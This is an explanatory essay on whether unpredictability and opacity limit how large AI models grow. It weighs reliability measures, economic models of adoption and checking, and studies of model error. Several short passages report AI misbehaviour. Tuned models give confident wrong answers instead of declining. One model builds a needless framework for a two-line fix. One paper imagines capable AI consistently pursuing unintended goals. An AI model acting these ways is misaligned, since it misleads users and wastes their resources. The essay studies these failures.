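# Whether unpredictability and opacity limit the growth of AI models

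## The argument for a ceiling and the argument against it

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to answer questions, write software and do office work. Their size is usually measured in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) lists the models of similar scale that companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced within the next two years, the largest of which had 530 billion parameters.

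The growth of AI models depends on chips, electricity, data, money and customers. Some people doubt that customers will want systems whose behaviour they cannot predict or understand. If they are right, there is a usability ceiling, a model size beyond which added unpredictability or opacity outweighs the added capability for users. Others reply that larger models become more reliable, so demand and growth will continue.

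Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with a ceiling on growth. Customers might accept large models for some tasks and refuse them for others, or they might hesitate for years and then adopt them everywhere. In either case, developers could keep building larger models.

### The basic terms

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools instead of only answering. Suppose an airline's agent handles refund requests. It looks up the booking, applies the policy, and pays or refuses, and it is right 95% of the time. That average describes the agent's capability, meaning how hard a task it can do, but not its reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs.

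Two such agents can have the same 5% error rate but differ in how predictable their errors are. Agent A wrongly refuses every claim in a foreign currency, which makes up 5% of requests, and gets all the others right. Agent B has a 5% chance of error on any request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency, meaning how reliably an agent gets the same outcome when a task is repeated, by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs when a task is run several times. Agent A scores 1 because each of its tasks always succeeds or always fails. Agent B scores 0.81 and has only a 77% chance of handling the same request correctly five times in a row. The airline can send foreign-currency claims to a clerk and trust Agent A with the rest. Agent B would make about 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions, and the airline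 would not know which decisions to check.

An agent's stated confidence might help if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. But Agent B could be perfectly calibrated while reporting 95% confidence on every request, and the airline would still not know which decisions to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure whether an agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

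Unpredictability is a user's inability to foresee whether a model will succeed at a given task or what it will do. Opacity is the lack of a usable account of why a model gave an output or how its developer built it. A model can be opaque but predictable. Agent A, for example, is opaque if nobody knows why it rejects foreign currency, even though everybody can predict that it will. Opacity about how a model was built may also have nothing to do with its size. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the leading developers had stopped publishing their models' sizes by 2024.

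How much unpredictability and opacity matter depends on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. Someone does in assisted use, as when a clerk approves each refund, but not in autonomous use. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

Size is also different from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 20 times as much training compute as the original Llama with 7 billion, according to AI as Normal Technology. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, so their active size is much smaller than their total size. A ceiling on size could therefore leave developers free to use more training compute.

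### Four steps to a ceiling

The ceiling argument has no standard statement. Its parts come from different people, several of whom reject the conclusion. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Larger models are less predictable or more opaque than smaller ones.
2. People and firms avoid systems that they cannot predict or understand.
3. The demand that developers lose in this way exceeds the demand that added capability brings them.
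4. Developers therefore stop enlarging their models.

Each step can fail while the other three hold.

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company Anthropic, provide the best-known support for step 1. They start from scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and training compute to its average error in predicting text. These curves fit very well, but specific skills do not follow them. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. The team also asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they chose because they oppose it. Accuracy rose with size to 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a purpose-built risk score, and the racial skew in the errors rose too. Nobody would have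 known of this ability without testing for it. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to be harder to characterize than smaller ones.

Samuel Bowman made the same point about developers in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), where he wrote that a laboratory that trains a larger model is "buying a mystery box". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still treated it as an open question whether specific capabilities can be predicted in advance.

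Much of this concerns predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained, which customers never have to do. The airline can run the finished model on last year's refund requests. Open-ended inputs are still a problem for the airline, because it can learn little from those requests about a kind that nobody has sent yet. Venkatesh Rao, in *What if bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster?*, proposes a mechanism that would hurt users directly. He suggests that larger models fit the details of an outdated snapshot of the world more closely, and so fail more sharply when the world changes. He published this in an AI-assisted section of his newsletter and gives no measurements of such failures, so it is a conjecture to test.

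The claim that customers stay away appears clearly in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, an August 2023 post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expected that many paying customers "may lose heart quickly" once they met invented facts. *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, a 2024 post by Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of an AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time but fails as a product because people expect software to work every time. The same post also shows how step 2 can fail, since advertisers and banks have long used error-prone systems to target advertisements and detect fraud, where a system only has to beat the previous one.

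Step 3 is a comparison that few people who find the argument plausible carry out. Marcus came closest when he reckoned that programmers and marketers would keep paying, but that their money could not sustain the industry's valuations. In the refund example, the airline chooses between the small Agent A and a larger model that is right 98% of the time but scatters its errors. With Agent A, it pays a clerk, say, $5 for each of the 50 foreign-currency claims in every 1,000 requests, or $250. The larger model makes 20 errors that nobody can locate. If a wrong refund decision costs $5, those errors cost $100 and the larger model wins. If it costs $100, they cost $2,000 and Agent A wins, since even a $1 check on every decision would cost $1,000. The two options cost the same at $12.50 per error. The same model can therefore be too unpredictable for one task and well worth using for another. The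 economist Joshua Gans has built a formal model of this adoption decision.

Industries do sometimes stop trying to increase a particular measure of performance. AI as Normal Technology notes that chip makers gave up on raising clock speeds in the 2000s, and that airlines came to prefer fuel efficiency to speed. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw downward pressure on model size in 2024, but they attributed it to cost. Ganguli and colleagues accepted that large models are unpredictable and still expected developers to build more of them. They reasoned that a developer earns its return across many uses, so it can do well on average without knowing which applications will fail. They also cited scientific interest and prestige as motives. If developers decide this way, step 4 fails even where some customers have left.

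### The reply that reliability rises with scale

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it is calibrated if it reports full confidence. A model that seldom fails must also be fairly consistent. On the consistency score above, a model with an average success rate of a scores at least (2a − 1)², because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it is 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

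Rabanser and colleagues accept the point in the limit but deny that it helps in practice, because models remain well short of perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Customers similarly give better models harder work. The results of their tests on 15 models were mixed for both sides. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

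People who believe in scaling have also named reliability as the weak point. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that he thought AI's economic impact was unlikely to be disappointing by 2030. Asked what would explain a disappointing impact, he said, "My answer would be reliability." In November 2025 he told Patel that the gap between the models' apparent ability and their economic impact confused him, but that he still expected strong economic forces to spread AI.

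Sceptics reply that errors are inherent in the method. Benedict Evans argued in *Are better models better?* (January 2025) that, as far as anyone knows, error rates are a fundamental property of the technology that a little more engineering will not fix. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* (mid-2026) adds that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since 2022, yet the best models still scored below 90% on ten benchmarks of realistic work.

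Most of those ten scores, however, are success rates, so they measure capability as defined above. Designers also tend to build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail. Scores for repeated runs are better evidence about reliability, but that evidence is mixed. On TaxBench, a test of tax work, the leading model succeeded on 78% of single runs and completed 29% of tasks correctly in all five runs. Scattered errors like Agent B's would produce almost exactly that result. On a banking version of the customer-service test τ-bench, the best model succeeded on 37% of single runs and completed 21% of tasks correctly in all four runs. Scattered errors would have reduced that second figure to about 2%, so the model's failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as Agent A's are.

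### A limit on some tasks, or a delay

Marcus predicted in the same post that programmers would keep using the models because they have the training to catch the errors. On this view, unpredictability determines where people use a model but is little evidence of how large it can usefully become. A firm can also buy a large model and restrict what it does. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss narrow products in which ordinary code handles the unusual cases. With such a product, the airline would get a fairly predictable refund service from a less predictable model.

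Cotra and Narayanan mainly discuss delay. Agents that book travel or drive cars have to fail in the real world before developers can correct the failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expected firms to need a decade or more to fit the technology into their work. Economists call a similar pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms pay for new procedures and rises once these are in place.

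Arachne doubts that delay explains everything. Programmers have had years to adapt, yet a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 developers found that coding agents raised coding activity by 180% and software releases by only 30%. Unreliable code could cause this gap, but so could slow human review or a shortage of ideas worth releasing.

### What would count as evidence

Nicholas Carlini points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that no known law limits language models the way the laws of physics keep a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. He asks anyone who believes in a limit to say in advance what result would change their mind. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who holds one of the four positions here.

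| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on model size | At equal price and speed, customers choose a smaller model over a larger one because they find it easier to predict or understand, and developers stop enlarging | Customers move to the largest model on offer, even for work that nobody checks |
| A limit on tasks | Firms use large models where a person checks the output and keep them out of similar work where nobody does, even as models improve | Autonomous use spreads to tasks in which errors are expensive |
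| A delay in adoption | Use keeps rising for years as firms test models and change their procedures | Use stays flat in trades that have finished adapting |
| Reliability that rises with scale | Within one model family, larger models are more consistent, robust and calibrated on the same tasks | Accuracy rises with size while those measures stand still or fall |

Complaints are weak evidence for a ceiling unless the people who complain also use the models less. A halt in growth would also be weak evidence, because it could have other causes. Training data or funding could run short, or developers could find better uses for their money than scaling. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports Sutskever's view that an age of scaling ended around 2025 and an age of research followed.

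Customers might also have all the capability they need. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Colin Raffel retells how a programmer asked Anthropic's model Fable to fix a simple display fault. Fable built a whole framework for running the application and taking screenshots, then made a two-line change. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. A customer who switches to a smaller model for that reason is saving time and money, and may still trust the larger one completely. An observer would have to offer the larger model at the smaller one's price and speed, and see who still declines it, to distinguish this customer from one who has met a usability ceiling.

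## What economic theory predicts

A customer who cannot foresee an AI model's errors has to weigh the average gain from using it against the average loss. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) builds a mathematical model of that choice and works out what a better AI model is worth to the people who make it. "Jagged" means that AI models do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same.

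One example is a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The short spans are stiff and the long ones sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the crossing on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who insists on an average below 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the engineer's average makes the bridge look safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, because a point picked at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones.

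### Adoption by a user who cannot see the gaps

In the full version, tasks lie along a line and the pylons become knowledge points, which are tasks that the AI model gets exactly right. Their density, λ, is the average number per unit of length. They fall at random, so some gaps are much longer than others. The correct answer also wanders at random along the line, so a known answer is a good guide only to nearby tasks. Between two points, the AI model has to interpolate. Its expected squared error on a task at distances a and b from the two points is ab/(a + b), which is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle.

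This error averages one sixth of the gap's length across a gap. The average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap containing a given task has an average length of 2/λ because longer gaps contain more tasks (the inspection paradox). The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ).

Users differ in how much error they can tolerate. Gans represents each user's tolerance by a number q, and sets the payoff from using the AI model on a task at 1 − error/q and the payoff from not using it at 0. A low q means high stakes or answers that are hard to verify. A "blind" user, who cannot see where the gaps are, must decide based on the average error alone, and adopts only if the expected error is at most q. This is equivalent to the ratio R = 3λq being at least 1.

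A user with q = 0.25 would face the following choices. The last column gives the payoff to a user who can see the expected error on each task and hands over only those worth handing over.

| Density λ | R | Payoff from using it on every task | Blind user's decision | Payoff to a user who can see the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.33 | Reject | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | −0.11 | Reject | 0.31 |
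| 2 | 1.50 | +0.33 | Adopt | 0.46 |

The blind user, who cannot see the gaps, rejects both the model with density λ = 1 and the one with λ = 1.2, so a developer earns nothing from this user by making the increase. A user who can see the gaps benefits from every increase in density, and hands over about half of all tasks at λ = 1 and 78% at λ = 2.

The density a user requires before adopting blindly rises in proportion to the stakes. A user with q = 0.025 would require a density of at least 13.3, compared with 1.33 for the user in the table. A denser model is usable for more tasks, so this limit gives developers a reason to keep improving their models.

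Gans lets the density λ stand for anything that widens what a model does reliably, including more parameters, more training data and better retrieval of documents, so density is not the same as model size. A developer can also make the gaps more even without changing the density. The gap that a user experiences is 1 + CV² times the average gap, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On the bridge, the mean is 5 metres and the standard deviation is 3, so CV is 0.6 and the experienced gap is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 metres. Randomly scattered points have a CV of 1, which makes the experienced gap twice the average.

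Perfectly even spacing would remove the penalty. The rejected model with λ = 1 would then have an expected error of 1/6 and a payoff of +0.33, the same payoff it would get from twice the density. Developers can make the spacing more even by collecting data for neglected fields or by training further on known clusters of failures. Gans finds that this work becomes more valuable relative to added density as density grows. A developer might therefore stop enlarging its models because closing gaps had become a better use of money, even though every customer would still prefer a larger model.

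### Buyers who misjudge the gaps

Firms often choose AI systems from published benchmark scores. A benchmark that takes one item from each field gives long and short gaps equal weight, as the engineer does with the spans. When points are randomly scattered, the error it measures is half the error that workers will meet. A manager with q = 0.25 who trusts such a benchmark will buy at any density above 0.67, but workers who use the system for everything gain only above 1.33. This manager would buy both models that the blind user in the table rejected.

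So unpredictability can lead to too much adoption at first, followed by disappointment. Under the ceiling argument, customers don't buy, whereas here the developer makes the sale but the firm may later cancel the system or confine it to a few safe tasks.

Gans's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, states the condition more generally. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation does most are the ones the system handles worst. The bridge example meets this condition because the walker covers every metre equally. Real tasks may instead cluster where knowledge is dense, since common requests tend to generate a lot of training data. A model could then be more reliable than its benchmark score suggests for a firm with ordinary requests, and less reliable for a firm with rare ones. The paper recommends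 that AI providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can reweight the scores for its own work. The airline in the refund example could do this with its booking records.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and miss improvements that would help them. In the later part of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, users must learn where a model is weak by trying it and checking the results, and each result is informative only about similar tasks. A cautious user delegates a task only when fairly sure that the error is below the threshold q, and gets feedback only on delegated tasks.

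Suppose the next version of the airline's agent handles foreign-currency claims correctly. The airline still sends these claims to the clerk, so it never finds out and has no reason to pay more for the new version. Gans calls this an abstention trap. He proves that an improvement in an area beyond the reach of a user's experience has no effect on what the user does until they try a task in that area, if they ever do.

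This trap comes closer to the ceiling argument than the adoption threshold does, because opacity could reduce the return on a larger model to zero. The customer's demand stops growing even though the larger model would be useful and has done no harm. But the trap lasts only until someone tests the larger model. The airline could learn of the improvement from one trial on fifty old claims, and a developer that has fixed a weakness has an incentive to advertise the fix. Users also revise their beliefs about a task when the model improves at similar tasks, so use can spread gradually from the tasks they already delegate.

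The trap therefore causes a delay, whose length should depend on the type of work. In a narrow workflow with fixed templates, a firm can learn a lot about the remaining tasks from a few trials. Open-ended work requires far more trials because tasks can differ in so many ways. Where a failed trial could injure somebody or lose a court case, a firm may reasonably put off trying for years.

### The condition for a true ceiling

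Let s be a model's size, B(s) the value of what it does for a customer, and D(s) the expected loss from errors and behaviour that the customer could not foresee. At equal price and speed, the customer wants the size at which B(s) − D(s) is greatest. There is a usability ceiling at size s* if every increase beyond it adds more to D than to B, that is, if D′(s) > B′(s) for all s above s*.

Rising unpredictability gives customers a reason to prefer a smaller model only if a larger one adds more to their expected loss than to their benefit. If a larger model adds 2 to the expected loss and 3 to the benefit, the customer still wants it. A large but constant loss may keep customers away from AI altogether, but it gives them no reason to prefer a small model to a large one. Developers will stop building larger models only if the added loss exceeds the added benefit for the customers who bring in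 most of the revenue.

Gans's assumptions rule out a ceiling of this kind. In his model, scaling only adds knowledge points, and each new point splits a gap in two, which never raises the expected error on any task. D therefore falls with every increase in size. His result is an entry barrier, because a customer who has crossed the threshold never has a reason to go back. He says he assumed that scaling never makes any task worse in order to isolate the problem of missing information. He concedes that if updates could make a model worse at some tasks, slow adoption might be sensible even for fully informed users.

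By his formulas, the expected error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), so doubling the density raises the error only if 1 + CV² more than doubles. Starting from randomly scattered points, CV would have to rise from 1 to above 1.73. Adding points can never raise the expected error, so the larger model would have to lose competence in some areas while gaining a great deal in others. Rao's conjecture that larger models fail more sharply when the world changes is of this type.

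Losses could also grow without more errors if each error cost more. Suppose a model fails on 4% of tasks at a cost of 100 per failure, and its larger successor fails on 2% at a cost of 300, perhaps because people trust it with more or take longer to notice its failures. The error rate halves, but the expected loss per task rises from 4 to 6. The customer should keep the older model unless the successor's work is worth at least 2 more per task.

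In one variation in the same paper, some customers do choose the less capable product. This variation assumes that large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones, as when they lead to lawsuits or injuries. One provider's model has a lower average error but more extreme failures, while its rival's errors are more even. Customers with low stakes choose the model with the lower average error, and those with high stakes choose the rival's.

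That division can end as the larger model grows. Suppose the more even model has a density of 1 and perfectly regular gaps, while the larger model has randomly scattered gaps. By the paper's formulas, every customer prefers the even model until the larger one reaches a density of 2. Between 2 and about 2.45, customers split according to their stakes. Above 2.45, the larger model has both a lower average error and milder extremes, so everyone prefers it. A preference for the steadier product therefore caps the growth of larger models only if they keep becoming more uneven as they grow, fast enough to cancel the benefit of their density.

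### The option of checking

In this theory, the blind user accepts the model's output without checking it. Most real customers can pay someone to check the output first, which changes the calculation considerably.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct output is worth V = 10, an uncaught error costs L = 300, and a check costs c = 4. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average payoff is pV − (1 − p)L without checking. With checking, it is pV − c, provided that the check catches every error and a rejected output costs nothing beyond the check.

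| Success rate p | Unchecked use | Checked use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −145.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | −5.5 | 5.5 |
| 98% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The model is worth using without checks only if it succeeds more than 96.8% of the time, but with checks it needs to succeed only more than 40% of the time. Checking saves more than it costs until the error rate falls below c/L, or 1.33%. Customers who can check therefore don't need to avoid an unpredictable model, and those who stop checking do so because the model has improved.

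The assumption that checks catch every error is optimistic, because people miss errors even when looking for them. If the checker catches 90% of errors, checked use at a 95% success rate is worth 4.0 instead of 5.5. It is worth nothing once the checker catches fewer than about 63%.

The table also shows how opacity could create a ceiling. A customer who checks everything gains only 0.4 when the success rate rises from 95% to 99%. If the larger model's outputs were longer or harder to follow, so that a check cost 4.5 instead of 4, that customer would be better off with the smaller model. A customer who was free to stop checking would still choose the larger model and earn 6.9. The ceiling would therefore apply only to customers who have to check, either because a regulator requires it or because they do not believe the 99% figure.

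Gans considers a different kind of check, which tells the user the expected error on the task at hand. A user with q = 0.25 should pay at most 0.26 per task for this check at a density of 1, 0.34 at the threshold density of 1.33, and 0.13 at a density of 2. He observes that human review is worth most when a system is almost good enough to use without it.

### What checking costs as models improve

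Workers also choose how thoroughly to check a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on the time that AI saves, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, a worker needs 5 minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/5). An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Under these assumptions, checking saves time on average if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

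Above that rate, the best policy is to check just long enough that 0.85% of drafts go out wrong, whether the model errs on 2% of drafts or on 20%. Cutting the model's error rate from 20% to 2% therefore saves the worker 11.5 minutes per draft but leaves the finished work no more reliable. Better models make the finished work more reliable only once they are good enough to go unchecked. A customer who complains that newer models have not done so may be right, and may still gain time from every upgrade.

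The exact figures depend on the assumption about how quickly people find errors. When Lijo changed this assumption, the share of errors that people missed was no longer constant. But under every version he tried, he still found that people who trust a model too much work faster and miss more errors.

Learning when to stop checking itself takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, a firm has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Guessing the error rate is risky, especially if the guess is too low. A worker who underestimates it tenfold can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, including the losses from missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

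Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that could check up to nine figures in each of a series of business briefs. When he gave it the drafter's true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, though it tended to check all or none. When he gave it a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its instructions, so the experiment tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about how people behave.

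Checking also limits how much a better model can speed up work. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, Lijo calculates that the time spent reviewing every output would cap the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times, even if the model never made a mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers estimated a speed-up of between 1.12 and 1.39 times when experts redo the failed outputs. For customers who review everything, then, the benefit B(s) flattens out as models approach perfection, which makes it hard to justify a higher price for a larger model.

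The person who checks the work often bears only part of the loss from a missed error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate and how hard to verify, and an employer who cares about results. The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A tiny difference in skill can therefore determine whether a worker does the job by hand, delegates and checks, or delegates without checking. In the model, better AI can reduce the employer's payoff because it leads some workers to stop checking too early.

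This could happen with the invented numbers from the last table if a clerk bears only 60 of the 300 that an uncaught error costs. Checking is then worthwhile for the clerk only if the model succeeds less than 93.3% of the time, whereas the employer wants checks up to 98.7%. If the firm replaces a 92% model with a 95% model, the clerk stops checking and the firm's payoff falls from 5.2 to −5.5. The payoff returns to 5.2 only when the success rate reaches about 98.5%.

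A firm in that dip would have good reason to refuse the upgrade, and to outsiders its refusal would look like a usability ceiling. But the dip comes from the clerk's incentives, and could occur even if the new model were easier to predict than the old one. A still better model would get the firm past the dip, and so would a rule that every output be checked, if the firm could enforce it.

Some economists and practitioners expect the cost of checking AI outputs to determine which tasks firms use AI for. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms, compares the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing it. Extracting fields from documents costs less to check than to do, even if somebody reviews every item, because a glance at the page is enough. Work that consists mostly of judgement costs nearly as much to check as to do, because a reviewer has to repeat nearly all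 the thinking. By this account, a more accurate model does little for judgement-heavy work unless its outputs are also easier to check, for instance because it flags low-confidence answers or cites passages that a reviewer can trace.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) starts from the same bottleneck but predicts that competitive pressure will push firms to deploy agents unverified, rather than hold back as the ceiling argument implies. As agents take on longer tasks, the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of having a person verify it. Longer tasks are also more likely to fail, because success rates multiply along an unchecked chain of steps, an effect that *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) includes in the cost of automating such a chain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects hidden risks to accumulate as firms deploy unverified agents. Demand for larger models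 would then keep growing as long as the damage went unnoticed or fell on someone other than the buyer.

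## Whether larger models make less predictable errors

Gans assumed that enlarging a model never makes it worse at any task. If that is false, the unforeseen errors of a larger model could outweigh the useful work it adds. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models to see whether people could anticipate errors more easily as the models improved.

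### The 2024 study

Ten of the models were GPT models from OpenAI, ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. Their known sizes ranged from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. Seventeen were trained only to predict text. The other fifteen were then tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions or to give answers that human raters like.

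Each model had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and rework information such as the times in a conference agenda. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, evasions and text that does not answer the question.

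They also asked people how hard the questions looked, and scored each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97. A model that solved everything up to some score and nothing beyond it would be easy to use, because a customer would know which questions to give it.

None of the models came close to that pattern. Larger and tuned models were right more often, and rewording a question was less likely to change the outcome. But they still made errors on easy questions as well as hard ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

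GPT-4 also almost never declined to answer. It gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided, and models seldom declined more often as the questions got harder. Tuning explains much of this. In the LLaMA and BLOOM families, which include nine matched pairs of tuned and untuned models, the tuned models avoided far fewer questions and got far more wrong. The share of wrong answers also rose considerably with training compute among untuned models, and it did not fall among tuned models.

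However, the small untuned models mostly "avoided" questions by producing text that nobody could read as an answer, not by declining to answer. Part of the change is therefore that larger models respond to what they are asked. This can still leave users worse off, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot than nonsense.

Whether the user loses overall depends on the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a small model gets 20 questions in 100 right and 20 wrong, and produces nonsense for the other 60. A larger model gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines 5. If a right answer adds 1, an unnoticed wrong answer subtracts L, and nonsense or a declined question counts as 0, the small model scores 20 − 20L and the larger one 50 − 45L. The small model scores higher only when L exceeds 1.2, but both scores are then negative, so the user would do better with neither.

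In general, a customer who cannot check answers has a reason to prefer the smaller model only if it gives more right answers for each wrong one. In this example, the larger model gives slightly more, 1.11 compared with 1 for the smaller model. But it does far worse on the measure that Zhou and colleagues emphasise, the share of wrong answers among all answers that are not right, which rises from 25% to 90%. Their finding that this share grew is therefore compatible with every customer preferring the larger model.

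### Whether people catch the errors

Zhou and colleagues also asked people recruited online to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say that they were unsure. Participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers, according to the news site Futurism. Models made few errors and people missed few of them only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check an answer quickly. People recognised hard questions as hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

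This matters for customers who rely on checking. In the earlier example of a model that is right 95% of the time, using the model with a checker became worthless once the checker caught fewer than about 63% of errors. A checker who missed 40% of errors would catch only 60%, just below that threshold. Futurism's range also includes right answers that people rejected, so it does not show how many participants were that poor at catching errors. Most participants were not experts, and a tax accountant reviewing tax answers should do better.

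More recent models can still produce errors that look sound. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models attempted 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading detail in the question. The detail lowered the chance that a model's written reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. The explanations stayed as coherent and the answers as repeatable, so a quick read or a second attempt would not have revealed the errors.

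### Criticism of the study

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four academics when the study came out. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, pointed out that the study covered models from 2023 because the journal received the paper in June of that year and took more than a year to publish it. OpenAI had meanwhile released o1, which works through a chain of reasoning before it answers. He tried some of the paper's questions on o1-preview by hand, and it did markedly better than GPT-4 had.

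Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who studies AI at the Open University of Catalonia, objected to the tasks because few people use language models for anagrams or very long sums, and both are unusually hard for the models. Models read text in chunks called tokens instead of letter by letter, so working with letters is awkward for them. People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to such tasks, but the errors may still follow another pattern that users can learn. A customer can learn from experience that a model is bad with letters, just as the airline can learn that Agent A is bad with foreign currency.

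Zhou and colleagues replied with examples from four newer models, including o1-preview. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, it reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The examples show that the behaviour persisted, but because the researchers picked them, they can't show how common it was. Haya Coll's trial supports the opposite conclusion but has the same weakness.

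Better evidence on easy questions came in February 2025 from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, for which researchers checked popular tests by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous questions. Almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned test, but flawed questions had caused many of the errors counted on the original tests. On one test, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after cleaning. The models still had no error-free range, though they were much closer to one than the original scores suggested.

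### Consistent errors and scattered errors

The 2024 study asked whether errors fall where people expect them. A second kind of unpredictability concerns what happens when the same model meets the same question again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured it by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error left after averaging over many attempts, so it measures mistakes the model makes every time. Variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's error-incoherence, which is 0 if every mistake is repeatable and 1 if none is.

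They mainly wanted to know how very capable AI might fail. A system with high bias would consistently pursue something its makers did not intend, while the failures of one with high variance would be more like industrial accidents. The same split also distinguishes the two refund agents. When a task can only succeed or fail, and the model succeeds with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Agent A's errors are all repeatable, so its variance and incoherence are zero. For Agent B, p is 0.95 on every request, so the squared bias is 0.0025, the variance is 0.0475 and the incoherence is 95%.

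Incoherence is a share, and a share can rise while the thing it is a share of shrinks. Here are two invented models, each with the same chance of success on every task:

| | Success rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Larger model | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The larger model is more incoherent, but it makes a quarter as many errors and its variance is less than half as large. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score equals 1 minus four times the average variance, so the smaller model scores 0.04 and the larger one 0.64. A buyer estimating the cost of an unforeseen error should look at the total error and the variance. Incoherence describes only the mix of remaining errors, which helps in deciding how to catch them.

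### How incoherence changes with reasoning and size

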